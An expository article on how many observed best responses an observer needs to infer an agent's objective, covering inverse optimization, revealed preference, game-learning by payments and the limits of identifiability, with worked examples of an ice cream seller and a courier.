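# How many best responses it takes to infer an agent's objective

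## The inference problem and how its difficulty is measured

To infer an agent's objective from its best responses, an observer watches the agent choose in a series of situations, assumes that each choice is the best one available by the agent's own standards, and looks for an objective that would explain those choices. The sample complexity of the problem is the number of choices the observer must see to infer the objective accurately enough. With well-chosen questions, about thirty answers can determine an unknown quantity to one part in a billion, but the same precision can take something like a billion billion rounds if the agent is still learning how to play.

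Several fields have studied the problem separately. Economists since Paul Samuelson have studied it as revealed preference. Operations researchers call it inverse optimization, which Burton and Toint began in 1992 by asking which edge lengths would make an observed route through a network the shortest. Machine learning researchers study it as inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent acts over many steps, and game theorists study it through a leader who commits to a strategy and watches a follower react. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) reviews much of this work together.

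### What one choice reveals

*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical resident who learns by watching an experienced physician. For each patient, the physician picks one of several possible treatments, and the resident sees only the pick. The model represents each treatment as a list x of d numbers, such as efficacy, side effects, recovery time and cost. The physician scores it by a weighted sum, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, with the same weights for every patient. The weight vector w is the objective, and d is its dimension. The set of treatments available for one patient is the menu, and m is the number of treatments on it. A treatment with the highest score on the menu is a best response.

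A shopper is another such agent. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) considers a buyer who faces new prices and a new budget every day and buys the bundle she values most among those she can afford. The menu is now infinite because goods are divisible. If her objective is linear, w_i is the value to her of a full unit of good i. She then shops greedily, ranking the goods by value per unit of money, w_i/p_i, and buying in that order until her budget runs out.

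Suppose the physician weighs only two attributes, benefit and mildness. Treatment x scores 0.8 on benefit and 0.3 on mildness, treatment y scores 0.5 and 0.7, and the physician picks x. Then 0.8w₁ + 0.3w₂ is at least 0.5w₁ + 0.7w₂, so w₁ is at least 4/3 of w₂. Benefit counts at least a third more than mildness. It might count fifty times more, and this choice would look exactly the same. In general, picking x over y shows that

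w·(x − y) ≥ 0

and no more than that. The inequality is a cut: a plane through the origin divides the candidate vectors w, and the observer throws away the ones on the wrong side. A menu of m actions gives m − 1 such inequalities at once, one for each rejected action. None of them contains a measurement of w, of the value of any treatment, or of how much worse the rejected ones were.

The shopper's purchases likewise bound only the ratios of her values. When she buys more of good i than of good j, she reveals that w_i/w_j ≥ p_i/p_j. Doubling every weight would change none of her purchases, so researchers fix the scale by convention, for instance by making the weights sum to one. Even then, some objectives remain impossible to tell apart. Ties remove a little more information. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) points out that an expert's pick reveals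 only one of the optimal items, so a learner who suggested something else cannot tell whether that suggestion was just as good.

In a game, the agent's options may stay fixed while its circumstances change. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, study a leader who announces the probability p_i of playing each of its actions i. The follower then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. If it picks action j over action k, the leader learns that Σ p_i (u(i,j) − u(i,k)) ≥ 0, where u is the follower's payoff table. As in the doctor's case, this is a linear inequality on an unknown vector. Here the vector is the payoff table, with one coordinate per entry, and the announced probabilities determine the inequality's coefficients.

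### Recovering, predicting, recommending

If an observer wants the objective itself, the precision ε is the largest error allowed in any coordinate of the estimate, once the scale is fixed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, use a version of this criterion for games with several agents. Their observer must output payoff tables that match the true ones to within ε in every cell, up to a term that does not depend on the agent's own action, since no behaviour could reveal such a term.

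Market researchers mostly want a forecast instead. In the definition used in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014), each day's prices and budget are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. From a sample of days, the observer produces a utility function, then predicts that on a new day the shopper will buy the bundle that maximises it. The prediction fails if that bundle is worth less to the shopper than the one she buys. The observer succeeds if predictions fail on at most a fraction ε of new days. Because the sample may be unrepresentative, the definition also allows a probability δ of missing this target; 1 − δ is the confidence. Here ε is a frequency of mistakes rather than a distance between weight vectors, and people who compare bounds across papers regularly confuse the two.

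Forecasting choices is harder than explaining past ones, the traditional task in economics. Afriat's theorem shows that if a finite record of purchases fits some utility function, it also fits one that is increasing, concave and piecewise linear. But a function that fits the record may forecast badly. Beigman and Vohra proved in 2006 that if the observer assumes only that utility is increasing and concave, no finite number of observations guarantees useful predictions. So every finite count of the observations needed depends on an assumption that further restricts the objective, usually that it is linear.

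The resident's aim is different again: to recommend treatments about as good as the physician's, by the physician's own lights. In each of T rounds the resident recommends x̂_t from the menu and then sees the physician's choice x_t. The regret adds up what the recommendations lost:

R_T = Σ w·(x_t − x̂_t), summed over the rounds t = 1, …, T.

No term is negative, because x_t is a best response. A recommendation that the physician would rate slightly below her own choice adds very little to the regret, though it counts as an error if the goal is to predict her choice.

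Recovering the objective takes care of recommending. Let ŵ be an estimate within distance ε of w, let all actions lie within distance 1 of the origin, and let the observer recommend the action x̂ that is best under ŵ. The loss in one round splits into two parts:

w·(x − x̂) = (w − ŵ)·(x − x̂) + ŵ·(x − x̂).

The last part is at most zero because x̂ is best under ŵ, and the part before it is at most 2ε because x and x̂ are at most 2 apart. A slightly wrong estimate can still predict the wrong action, because it can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal actions. Conversely, predictions can be exact, or regret small, while w remains unknown. For example, a shopper who faces the same prices and budget every day is perfectly predictable after one purchase, but the observer still knows very little about her weights.

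### Who picks the questions

An observer may be able to choose the situations an agent responds to, as a seller does by setting prices, or may have only those that chance or other people supplied, as a researcher does with a file of old receipts. Learning theory calls the first case active and the second passive. Balcan and colleagues worked out both cases for a shopper with a linear objective over d goods. When chance supplies the prices, the observer needs about d/ε observations to predict her purchases with errors on at most a fraction ε of days. When the observer sets prices and budgets, they can recover her weights exactly with a number of questions proportional to d·L, where L is the number of bits needed to write down each weight.

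The two figures measure slightly different things, one concerning forecasts and the other the weights themselves, so they are not strictly comparable, but the contrast is still informative. As the surviving candidates for w draw closer together, there are fewer price lists under which they would lead to different purchases. The seller can post such a list, while the passive researcher has to wait for one to turn up, which may never happen. Zhang and colleagues remark that a fixed set of behavioural data is often not enough to determine what the agents want.

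Observations that the learner doesn't choose may be random or set by an adversary. In the resident's problem, an adversary may pick each menu after seeing everything that came before. The adversary could repeat one uninformative menu forever, so recovering w can't be guaranteed, though guarantees about regret are still possible.

### Growth rates

Most results in this subject give only the rate at which the number of observations grows, not an exact count. Saying that a method needs O(d/ε) observations means that some constant times d/ε is always enough. Ω(d/ε) means that every method needs at least some constant times d/ε, and Θ(d/ε) means that both statements hold. A tilde, as in Õ or Ω̃, means that the bound omits logarithmic factors. For the shopper, the full theorem of Balcan and colleagues gives an upper bound of O((d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε) and a lower bound of Ω((d − 1 + log(1/δ))/ε).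 These match except for one factor of log(1/ε), so a summary that ignores logarithms can give Θ(d/ε). The confidence enters only through log(1/δ), so near-certainty requires few additional observations.

Big-O notation omits constant factors, which can be large. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) proves a regret bound of O(√d) for the resident's problem, but the constant in front of √d is 2²¹, about two million. Sakaue did not try to reduce it.

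A count is polylogarithmic in 1/ε if some fixed power of log(1/ε) bounds it. Three rates come up again and again:

| Precision ε | log₂(1/ε) | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 20 | 10⁶ | 10¹² |

Each additional decimal digit of precision adds three or four observations in the logarithmic column, multiplies the number of observations by ten in the next column, and multiplies it by a hundred in the last. At one observation per second, the observations in the bottom row would take twenty seconds, eleven and a half days, and about 32,000 years, respectively.

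Logarithmic growth is also about the best possible when recovering an objective from a finite menu. An answer picked from m actions carries at most log₂ m bits, and specifying d unknown numbers to precision ε takes about d·log₂(1/ε) bits. Recovering those numbers therefore takes at least about d·log₂(1/ε)/log₂ m answers, however the questions are chosen. Zhang and colleagues apply this argument to games with n agents and M joint action profiles, which have nM payoffs to learn, and get a lower bound of Ω̃(nM)·log(1/ε) rounds.

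The argument does not apply to an infinite menu, because one answer can then carry any amount of information. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a shopper who needs her goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and who reveals those proportions in a single purchase. Her choice still gives only inequalities, but there are infinitely many of them, and together they rule out all but one candidate.

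How a procedure is classified also depends on whether its bound counts updates or rounds of play. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) analyses a procedure that pays agents in order to learn their payoffs. Each update shrinks the interval of uncertainty by at least a tenth, so the number of updates is logarithmic in 1/ε. But the agents are still learning, so an update on an interval of width τ takes about 1/τ² rounds. The last few updates take more rounds than all the earlier ones together, and the total number of rounds grows as 1/ε².

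### Bits, and the other parameters

Work on games often uses L, the number of bits in each payoff, instead of ε. A number between 0 and 1 with L binary digits is a multiple of 2^−L, so rounding an estimate to the nearest multiple gives the exact number if the error is below half of 2^−L. Recovering an L-bit payoff therefore requires a precision of about ε = 2^−L, which for twenty bits is about one part in a million. Then log₂(1/ε) = L, so "polynomial in L" and "polylogarithmic in 1/ε" mean the same thing. If the payoffs are fractions with up to L bits in the denominator, two different ones can be as close as 2^−2L, which only doubles the logarithm.

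The translation also applies to lower bounds. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) gives a constant-size game with several possible follower types in which any learner that sees only the follower's actions can suffer regret of order 2^(2L) over about as many rounds. With ε = 2^−L, this is 1/ε², the last column of the table.

Even when the number of samples grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, it can grow very quickly with other parameters. The algorithm of Bacchiocchi and colleagues finds the leader's best commitment with a number of samples that is polynomial in L but exponential in either the leader's or the follower's number of actions. An earlier lower bound by Peng and colleagues shows that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. Among other steps, the algorithm tests the corners of the regions in which each follower action is best.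 By the general formula, one region can have up to 184,756 corners when each side has ten actions, and up to about 140 billion when each has twenty. In games with many players, the number of payoffs also grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten agents with two actions each have 10,240 payoffs between them, and twenty such agents have about 21 million. The lower bound of Zhang and colleagues rises in step with the number of payoffs, even when one decimal digit of precision is enough.

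## What best responses can and cannot reveal

Counting observations makes sense only if the agent's choices can determine its objective. If two objectives lead to the same choice in every situation the observer could arrange, no number of observations can distinguish them. Whether an objective is identifiable depends on what the agent can choose among, what the observer can change, and how far the observer can trust the agent to choose well.

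### Changes that alter no choice

An ice cream seller sets up each morning at the beach or at the park, before she knows which of the two her only rival has picked. Her payoffs, in hundreds of dollars, are:

| | Rival at the beach | Rival at the park |
|---|---|---|
| She is at the beach | 2 | 8 |
| She is at the park | 5 | 4 |

If she thinks the rival will be at the beach with probability q, the beach is worth 2q + 8(1 − q) to her and the park 5q + 4(1 − q). She prefers the beach when 4(1 − q) > 3q, so she switches to the park at q = 4/7. An observer who saw her choice at every q would learn this switching point and could infer from it that choosing the beach over the park gains her 4/3 as much when the rival is at the park as it loses her when he is at the beach.

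Multiplying all four payoffs by ten doesn't change the point at which she switches, 4/7. That point also stays the same if, instead, the rival plays loud music at the beach that she can hear all over town, which lowers her payoff by 6 whenever he is there. The left column becomes −4 and −1, but the gap between the rows is still 3. Nothing she does affects where he goes, so her dislike of the music never affects her choice.

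The same holds in games with any number of players. Agent i's payoff is u_i(a_i, a_−i), where a_i is its own action and a_−i is the actions of all the others. A positive affine change replaces this payoff with λ_i·u_i(a_i, a_−i) + t_i(a_−i), where λ_i is any positive number and t_i is any function of the others' actions. It changes none of agent i's choices. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026) call two games equivalent if making such a change to each agent's payoff turns one game into the other.

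Equivalent games have the same best responses and the same equilibria, but they can differ in ways that an outsider would care about. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. For example, mutual cooperation might give each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Subtracting 4 from each player's payoff whenever the other cooperates produces an equivalent game. Both players still defect, but mutual cooperation now gives each of them −1, and mutual defection gives each of them 1, the highest payoff either can get. Because both players defect in either game, no record of their play could show whether they would be better off cooperating.

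### Why payments fix the scale

Zhang and colleagues use a stricter notion. They call two games strategically equivalent if the games differ only in the added terms, so the scale has to match as well. In their setting the observer, called the principal, can pay the agents. The principal ε-learns the game if its payoff tables Ũ_i meet the cell-by-cell criterion described earlier, which in symbols is

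|U_i(a) + W_i(a_−i) − Ũ_i(a)| ≤ ε

for every agent i and every combination of actions a, where W_i may be any function of the others' actions. No factor λ_i appears, so an observer who sees only choices could never meet this definition for small ε: a payoff table and the same table divided by ten produce identical behaviour.

Because payments add to the agent's payoff, the principal can measure the gap between two actions in dollars by finding the payment at which the agent switches. Suppose the rival is certain to be at the beach, which makes the park better for the seller by 3. The principal offers her a growing sum to go to the beach anyway. If she responds at once to each offer, she switches at $300. If all her payoffs were ten times larger, she would switch at $3,000.

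Payments have this effect because the agent values the money itself. Prices in the usual model of a shopper are also in dollars, but they don't, because the shopper gets no value from unspent money and her budget only limits what she can buy.

This assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the agent whichever action it takes and however much money it already has. It also defines the objective in dollars, so the principal still can't tell whether $100 matters more to one agent than to another. Payments don't reveal the added term either. They can show how much it takes to change the seller's action, but she doesn't control what her rival does, so paying her for her own actions won't show how much she would pay to be rid of his music.

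### Games that best responses cannot tell apart

The moderator that Alanqary and colleagues study, which could be a navigation app suggesting routes to drivers, cannot pay the agents. In each round it announces a probability distribution over combinations of actions, draws one combination, and privately recommends to each agent its action in that combination. Agents don't have to comply, but an agent that knows the distribution can infer from its recommendation what the others have probably been told, and it then plays a best response to that belief. By varying the distribution, the moderator can give an agent any belief about the others and find out how the agent would respond to each.

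Even all of these answers together can leave more undetermined than scale and shift. The simplest case is an action that is never best. Suppose the seller earns 8 when she and her rival are in different places and 0 when they are in the same place, and that she could also go to the town square and earn 3 wherever he is. The square beats the beach when he is at the beach and beats the park when he is at the park. But he is in one of the two places with probability at least one half, so going to the other earns her at least 4 on average, and she never goes to the square. She would behave the same way if the square paid 2 or cost her a thousand.

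More surprisingly, the problem extends to actions that the agent does choose. Alanqary and colleagues prove this with two games in which one player has four actions and the other has two. The seller can illustrate the same effect. Give her a pier near the beach and a gate near the park as further pitches, and consider two possible sets of payoffs:

| Pitch | Game A, rival at beach | Game A, rival at park | Game B, rival at beach | Game B, rival at park |
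|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Pier | 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Gate | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Park | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

In both games she picks the beach when q is below 1/3, the pier between 1/3 and 1/2, the gate between 1/2 and 2/3, and the park above 2/3. For example, moving from beach to pier gains her 2 or loses her 1 in game A, and gains her 4 or loses her 2 in game B, so she switches at the same point. Yet rescaling and shifting the payoffs in A cannot produce those in B. The beach and park rows are the same in both games, so the scale factor would have to be one and the added terms zero, but the pier rows differ.

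The games differ in how she ranks the pitches below her first choice. At q = 0.45, she goes to the pier in both games. The beach is worth 4.4 to her in both, but the gate is worth 4.25 in A and 4.9 in B. If the council closed the pier, she would move to the beach in A and to the gate in B. The moderator can't close the pier, so it never observes which pitch she would move to.

Alanqary and colleagues characterise exactly which games share their best responses. They represent each of an agent's actions as a point whose coordinates are the agent's payoffs against each combination of the others' actions. A belief about the others' actions is a direction, and the best response is the point farthest in that direction. Because probabilities are never negative, only the part of the outline that faces non-negative directions matters. To remove the rest, they take the convex hull of the points and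 add every point that is no better in any coordinate than some point in the hull. This gives a solid with flat faces and an action at each corner. The beliefs under which an action is best form that corner's normal cone, and all the cones together form the solid's normal fan. Two games are indistinguishable under best responses exactly when, for every agent, the two solids have the same normal fan with the same actions attached to the same cones. The faces can therefore move in or out without changing the best responses, as long as they keep their angles and no corner appears or disappears.

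The seller's outline is a chain of three sloping edges. Her switching points determine the slopes of these edges but not their lengths. Her four pitches have eight payoffs in total, and subtracting two for the added terms and one for the scale leaves five numbers to learn. Her best responses supply only three of them, the switching points. With two pitches, there is only one number to learn, and the single switching point supplies it.

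The characterisation needs every action to be best under some belief. The condition in Alanqary and colleagues is slightly too weak to guarantee this. They require that no action be weakly dominated, meaning that no other single action is at least as good in every case and better in some. The town square meets that condition even though it is not best under any belief.

Economists had studied the same relation between games much earlier. Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, showed that in almost all games, shared best responses determine the payoff differences between two actions, up to a positive factor, only when some belief makes both actions best at once. In their example, a player and an opponent each have three actions. The player's first action pays x, −x or −2x, depending on what the opponent does, the second always pays zero, and the third pays −2y, −y or y. The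 first and third actions are like bets of sizes x and y, and the second is like not betting. If π₁, π₂ and π₃ are the probabilities of the opponent's actions, the player prefers the x bet to not betting when π₁ ≥ π₂ + 2π₃, and the y bet to not betting when π₃ ≥ π₂ + 2π₁. These conditions don't depend on x or y, and they can't both hold. The player therefore never has to weigh one bet against the other, so an observer can't infer the relative sizes of x and y from the player's best responses.

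Such cases are common. Morris and Ui find the same gap in all games with diminishing marginal returns, where each further step up in an action gains the agent less than the last. Checking whether two games share their best responses can be hard even when both payoff tables are known. Tewolde and Conitzer prove that the problem is co-NP-hard with three or more players, so probably no method solves it quickly for all large games.

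An agent's objective is easier to infer when the agent sometimes makes mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues also consider a noisy agent that may switch to any action at least as good for it as the recommended one. The moderator can then compare actions in pairs, including pairs that are never both best responses at once. In almost all games without weakly dominated actions, these comparisons determine the payoffs up to scale and shift, and the number of distributions the moderator must try grows only with log(1/ε).

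How much the lost information matters depends on what the observer wants. Games A and B always lead to the same choices under the present rules, so an observer who only wants to predict or recommend choices can use either one. Alanqary and colleagues give a low-regret recommendation algorithm that needs only best responses. But a council that wants to know how a fee would change the seller's choice needs to know which game she is playing. If it charges $50 for the pier when q is 0.45, she leaves for the beach in game A and for the gate in game B.

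### When the agent may be mistaken

So far the agent has known what is good for it, and even the noisy one never did worse than its recommendation. In 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is the objective, and a planner p, which is the procedure that turns the objective into behaviour. The output p(R) is a policy π, a complete rule for what the person does in every situation. They let the observer know the whole policy from the start, so further watching would add nothing. The argument then runs:

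1. The observer's only evidence is the policy, so every pair of planner and reward with p(R) = π fits it equally well.
2. Every reward function belongs to such a pair. Whatever R is, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all.
3. Preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd pairs. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines turn the policy into a pair: a planner that follows it blindly, with a reward of zero everywhere, or a planner that greedily collects a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does.
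4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complicated than these, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

They also show that simplicity cannot determine even the sign of the reward. Replacing R with −R and the planner with one that negates its reward before planning leaves the behavior unchanged. For example, a seller who wants money and is good at making it can also be described as one who wants to lose money and always fails. The programs for the two descriptions differ only slightly in length.

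Choosing the wrong one of these pairs could lead to high regret. Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the observer adopts on the person's behalf, some reward function gives that policy at least half the maximum possible regret. Since every reward function fits, the observer can't rule that one out.

Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that the first two steps are nearly trivial. The third holds in any programming language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward. The fourth, which they call a conjecture, is the weak point. They support it with evidence about biases, such as an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to contain the size of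 each such effect. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and a person's own answers change with the order of the questions. Nobody has found a simple formula that separates aims from errors.

This evidence makes it plausible that the reasonable pair is complicated, but the fourth step requires it to be more complicated than the alternatives. The policy is also complicated, because a human brain produces it, and the shortest program for it might well contain something like human desires and human reasoning. The argument may also prove too much, since one could similarly write the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and leave the laws of nature empty, yet physicists manage to separate the two. These points make the fourth step doubtful, but they don't solve the problem of the reversed reward. The two descriptions differ by a handful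 of symbols, which of them is shorter depends on the programming language, and no observation will ever be evidence for one over the other.

AI alignment researchers have posed the easy goal inference problem, in which an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find a reasonable account of what she wants. The problem is easy only compared with the real one. The table lets the observer imitate her perfectly, but to do better than she does, it has to know which of her choices were mistakes, and that requires a model of her errors. Machine learning researchers usually choose the model that predicts best, but here all the candidates predict perfectly. Simple error models may be good enough for driving, but for designing a city or running a company, describing how people fall short could be as hard as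 describing everything they do.

### What restores identification, and at what cost

The observer can assume, as most of the theory does, that the agent plays best responses. This fixes the planner and leaves only the objective to infer. But the observer then treats every mistake as evidence of what the agent wants. If a chess player overlooks a threat and loses her queen, the observer concludes that she wanted to lose it. If she keeps overlooking threats of that kind, more data makes the observer surer of the wrong answer.

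A milder assumption is that the agent makes random errors but is more likely to choose better actions. Assuming this can reveal more about the objective than assuming perfect rationality, as the noisy agent shows, but Mindermann and Armstrong point out that the inference goes wrong when the agent repeatedly errs in the same direction. Evans and colleagues instead assumed particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and overvaluing immediate rewards, and inferred their strength together with the agent's preferences. This works to the extent that the assumed biases match the agent's actual ones.

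Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs beliefs that no observation can supply, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. They argue that people must already share some of them, because people constantly judge each other's aims and lapses and often agree. An observer who tries to get the assumptions by asking people which of their own choices were mistakes would still have to decide which answers to trust, because the answers change with how the question is asked.

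Richer data helps with a different part of the problem. If the agent is optimal, watching it in a wide enough range of environments can remove the ambiguity that comes from seeing it in only one. Closing the pier would separate games A and B, and payments would fix the scale. All of this requires control over the agent's situation, which an observer with only old records doesn't have. Payments also cost more as the observer demands more precision. Zhang and colleagues show that the smallest total payment that suffices is proportional, up to constant factors, to the smallest number of rounds. And a payment measures a gap correctly only if the agent weighs money correctly. If the seller overvalues immediate cash, she will switch pitches for less than the move costs her, and the observer will record a gap that is too small.

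## Why chosen questions need only logarithmically many answers

Suppose the agent always plays a best response and weighs money correctly, and the observer can arrange any menus and payments. The number of answers the observer needs then grows only with log(1/ε). A simple search achieves this and uses close to the minimum number of answers, which is set by how many bits each answer can carry.

For example, a courier works each evening in one of five city districts. An evening in each is worth between $0 and $100 to her, depending on tips, traffic and hills. A dispatcher sees where she goes and can offer bonuses for particular districts. He wants to know, to within ten cents, how much more or less each district is worth to her than the city centre. In units of $100, her utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the ten-cent tolerance is ε = 0.001.

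### Counting the possible answers

If an objective has d unknown numbers, each between 0 and 1, then choosing values slightly more than 2ε apart for each number gives about (1/(2ε))^d possible objectives. No estimate can be within ε of two of them, so to estimate every objective to within ε, the observer must be able to arrive at that many different estimates.

Each question may depend on the answers so far, so a plan for k questions branches like a tree. The opening question has at most m answers, each of them leads to another question with at most m answers, and so on, which makes at most m^k different records. One record leads to one estimate, so m^k must be at least (1/2ε)^d. Taking logarithms gives

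k ≥ d·log₂(1/2ε) / log₂ m,

and for small ε the 2 hardly matters. Allowing the observer to fail sometimes makes almost no difference. An observer who may fail one time in ten still needs records for nine-tenths of the objectives, and this saves about 0.15 of a bit in total.

The courier's choices depend only on differences in utility between districts, so the dispatcher has to estimate four numbers, the gaps between the centre and each of the other districts. Each gap lies between −1 and 1. An estimate accurate to within 0.001 covers an interval 0.002 long, so each gap has 1,000 distinguishable values, and the four together have 10¹² combinations. Just under a third of these, about 310 billion, are possible, because all five utilities have to lie between 0 and 1. Sixteen answers from a menu of five can produce about 150 billion different records, which is too few, and seventeen can produce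 about 760 billion, so the dispatcher needs at least 17 evenings, whatever bonuses he offers.

Zhang and colleagues prove their lower bound for games in the same way. They set every agent's payoff for one of its actions to zero, which removes the freedom to add a term that no behaviour reveals. They then fill each remaining cell at random with one of the values 0, 2ε, 4ε and so on up to 1. With n agents and M combinations of actions, at least nM/2 cells remain, each holding about log₂(1/ε) bits. Each round shows the principal one of the M combinations, so it needs a number of rounds of order

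nM·log(1/ε) / log M.

If two couriers each choose among the five districts and each cares where the other goes, there are 40 gaps to learn, and by the count, learning them takes at least 83 evenings. The proof doesn't depend on how the agents choose, so the bound also holds for agents that make mistakes or are still learning.

### Finding the bonus at which the agent switches

To compare the harbour with the centre, the dispatcher offers $200 for the centre, $200 + p for the harbour, and nothing elsewhere. The other three districts are worth at most $100 each to the courier, so she won't choose them. She goes to the harbour when p is greater than the gap, which is the centre's value to her minus the harbour's.

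Say the gap is $23.70. The dispatcher knows only that it lies between −$100 and $100, so he starts in the middle, with p = 0. She goes to the centre, so the gap is positive. He tries $50 and she goes to the harbour, so the gap is below $50. At $25 she goes to the harbour again, and at $12.50 she goes to the centre. After four evenings he knows that the gap is between $12.50 and $25. Each answer halves the interval, and after ten evenings it runs from about $23.63 to $23.83. The midpoint, $23.73, is within ten cents of every value in the interval.

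This is binary search. After k answers, an interval of length 2 shrinks to length 2/2^k, so its midpoint is off by at most 1/2^k, or 1/1,024 after ten answers. The dispatcher repeats the search for the other three districts and has estimates of all four gaps after 40 evenings.

The counting bound was 17 because it allows log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, per answer, and forty bits at that rate would take about 17 answers. Most of the difference comes from the three districts that he priced out each evening, which left only two to choose from and so limited each answer to at most one bit.

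To get more from each answer, the dispatcher could choose bonuses that make her equally likely, as far as he knows, to go to any of the five districts. Each answer would then eliminate four-fifths of the remaining candidates. Compared with questions that have two possible answers, menus of m options can reduce the number of questions by at most a factor of log₂ m. But he would be narrowing down all four gaps together, and the few remaining candidates could still differ widely in one of them.

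Zhang and colleagues use a cheaper version of the search, in which the principal pays only for the action being tested. The reference is then the agent's favourite action, since she prefers it to the other unpaid ones. The smallest payment that makes her switch equals the favourite's utility minus the tested action's. This difference lies between 0 and 1, half the earlier range, so nine questions per action are enough. The dispatcher would offer no bonuses on the first evening to see where the courier goes, then spend nine evenings on each of the other four districts, for a total of 37. He would pay nothing on evenings when she stays with her favourite, whereas the first scheme costs him around $200 every evening.

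The dispatcher could spend even less if he accepted more than logarithmically many rounds. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a principal who raises the payment for one action from zero in steps of ε until the agent switches. This principal pays only once per action, and each payment exceeds the gap by at most ε. The dispatcher would therefore pay the sum of the four gaps plus at most ten cents for each district. But the number of rounds grows as m/ε, so one district could take about a thousand evenings, and all four nearly eleven years.

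In a game, the principal can run the same search on one agent while fixing the others' actions. It pays each of the others 2 to take a chosen action, and they comply because utilities are at most 1. The remaining agent then faces an ordinary single-agent choice. Repeating this for every agent and every combination of the others' actions takes O(nM·log(1/ε)) rounds, which is within a factor of log M of the lower bound. For the two couriers, it takes about 400 evenings, compared with the minimum of 83. Each evening, the dispatcher pays one courier to go to a particular district and learns only from the other.

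Raising payments slowly no longer keeps the cost down when there are several agents. To learn how much one courier values each district when the second is at the harbour, the dispatcher has to get the second courier there every evening until the search ends, and pay her each time if she would rather be elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that the cost of learning a game with n agents can be at least a constant times the number of rounds it takes to learn one with n − 1.

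### Cutting through the middle

The four gaps were separate unknowns because nothing linked the courier's values for different districts. If her values instead depend on d attributes, with weights w, then a city of a hundred districts still has only d numbers to learn. Suppose the dispatcher leaves two districts in play, with attributes x and y, and offers p more for y than for x. If she goes to x, he learns that

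w·(x − y) ≥ p.

This is a cut like the earlier ones, but the bonus shifts the plane, so it need not pass through the origin.

If the observer can find two districts that differ in only one attribute, he can search for that attribute's weight alone. With such a pair for each of the d attributes, he can recover all the weights in about d log₂(1/ε) questions. Often he doesn't have such pairs and has to ask questions whose answers depend on several weights at once. Each question should then rule out a good share of the candidate weights whichever way the agent answers.

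A cut through the centroid, the average of all remaining candidates, removes a substantial fraction of them whichever side the answer rules out. The set of candidates is convex because it consists of all the points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any plane through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. Each answer therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, about 63%.

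A cone is the worst case. In d dimensions, its centroid lies 1/(d + 1) of the way up from the base. A cut through the centroid parallel to the base leaves a tip that is a copy of the cone scaled by a factor of d/(d + 1), so the tip has (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume. This fraction is 4/9 for a triangle and about 0.39 in ten dimensions, and it falls towards 1/e as d grows, without reaching it.

If each of the d weights can initially be anywhere between 0 and 1, the candidates fill a volume of 1. After k cuts, at most (1 − 1/e)^k of that volume remains, which is less than ε^d once k exceeds about 1.5·d·log₂(1/ε). For four weights and ε = 0.001, this takes at most 61 cuts. It would take 40 if each cut exactly halved the volume.

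An earlier method by Cohen, Lobel and Paes Leme is simpler to compute but takes many more steps. It encloses the candidates in an ellipsoid, cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, and encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid, which adds back most of the volume that the cut removed. Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016) point out in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* that each step removes only a fraction 1 − e^(−1/2d) of the volume, which is under 5% in ten dimensions. The method therefore needs about d steps to match one centroid cut.

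### Small volume, large error

An observer who has found every weight to within ε has reduced the candidates to a volume of at most (2ε)^d, but a volume that small doesn't guarantee that every weight is known to within ε. With two weights between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.001, a strip of candidates 1 long and a millionth wide has an area of only ε², yet it fixes one weight to six decimal places and leaves the other completely open. Cutting the strip in half crosswise halves the uncertainty about the open weight, while cutting it in half lengthwise removes the same area but only narrows the weight that is already known precisely enough.

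The relevant measure is the width in a direction u, which is the largest value of u·(x − y) for any two surviving objectives x and y. This is the most that two surviving objectives can differ on a question about u. An observer who can choose any direction can always cut across the widest one. The problem is harder when someone else chooses the direction and the observer chooses only where along it to cut.

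Lobel and colleagues study this intermediate case. In each round, the observer receives a direction u, which may be the hardest one available. The observer guesses the value of θ·u, where θ is an unknown vector of length at most 1, and learns only whether the guess was too high. A guess that is off by more than ε counts as a mistake, and the observer tries to make as few mistakes as possible over an unlimited number of rounds.

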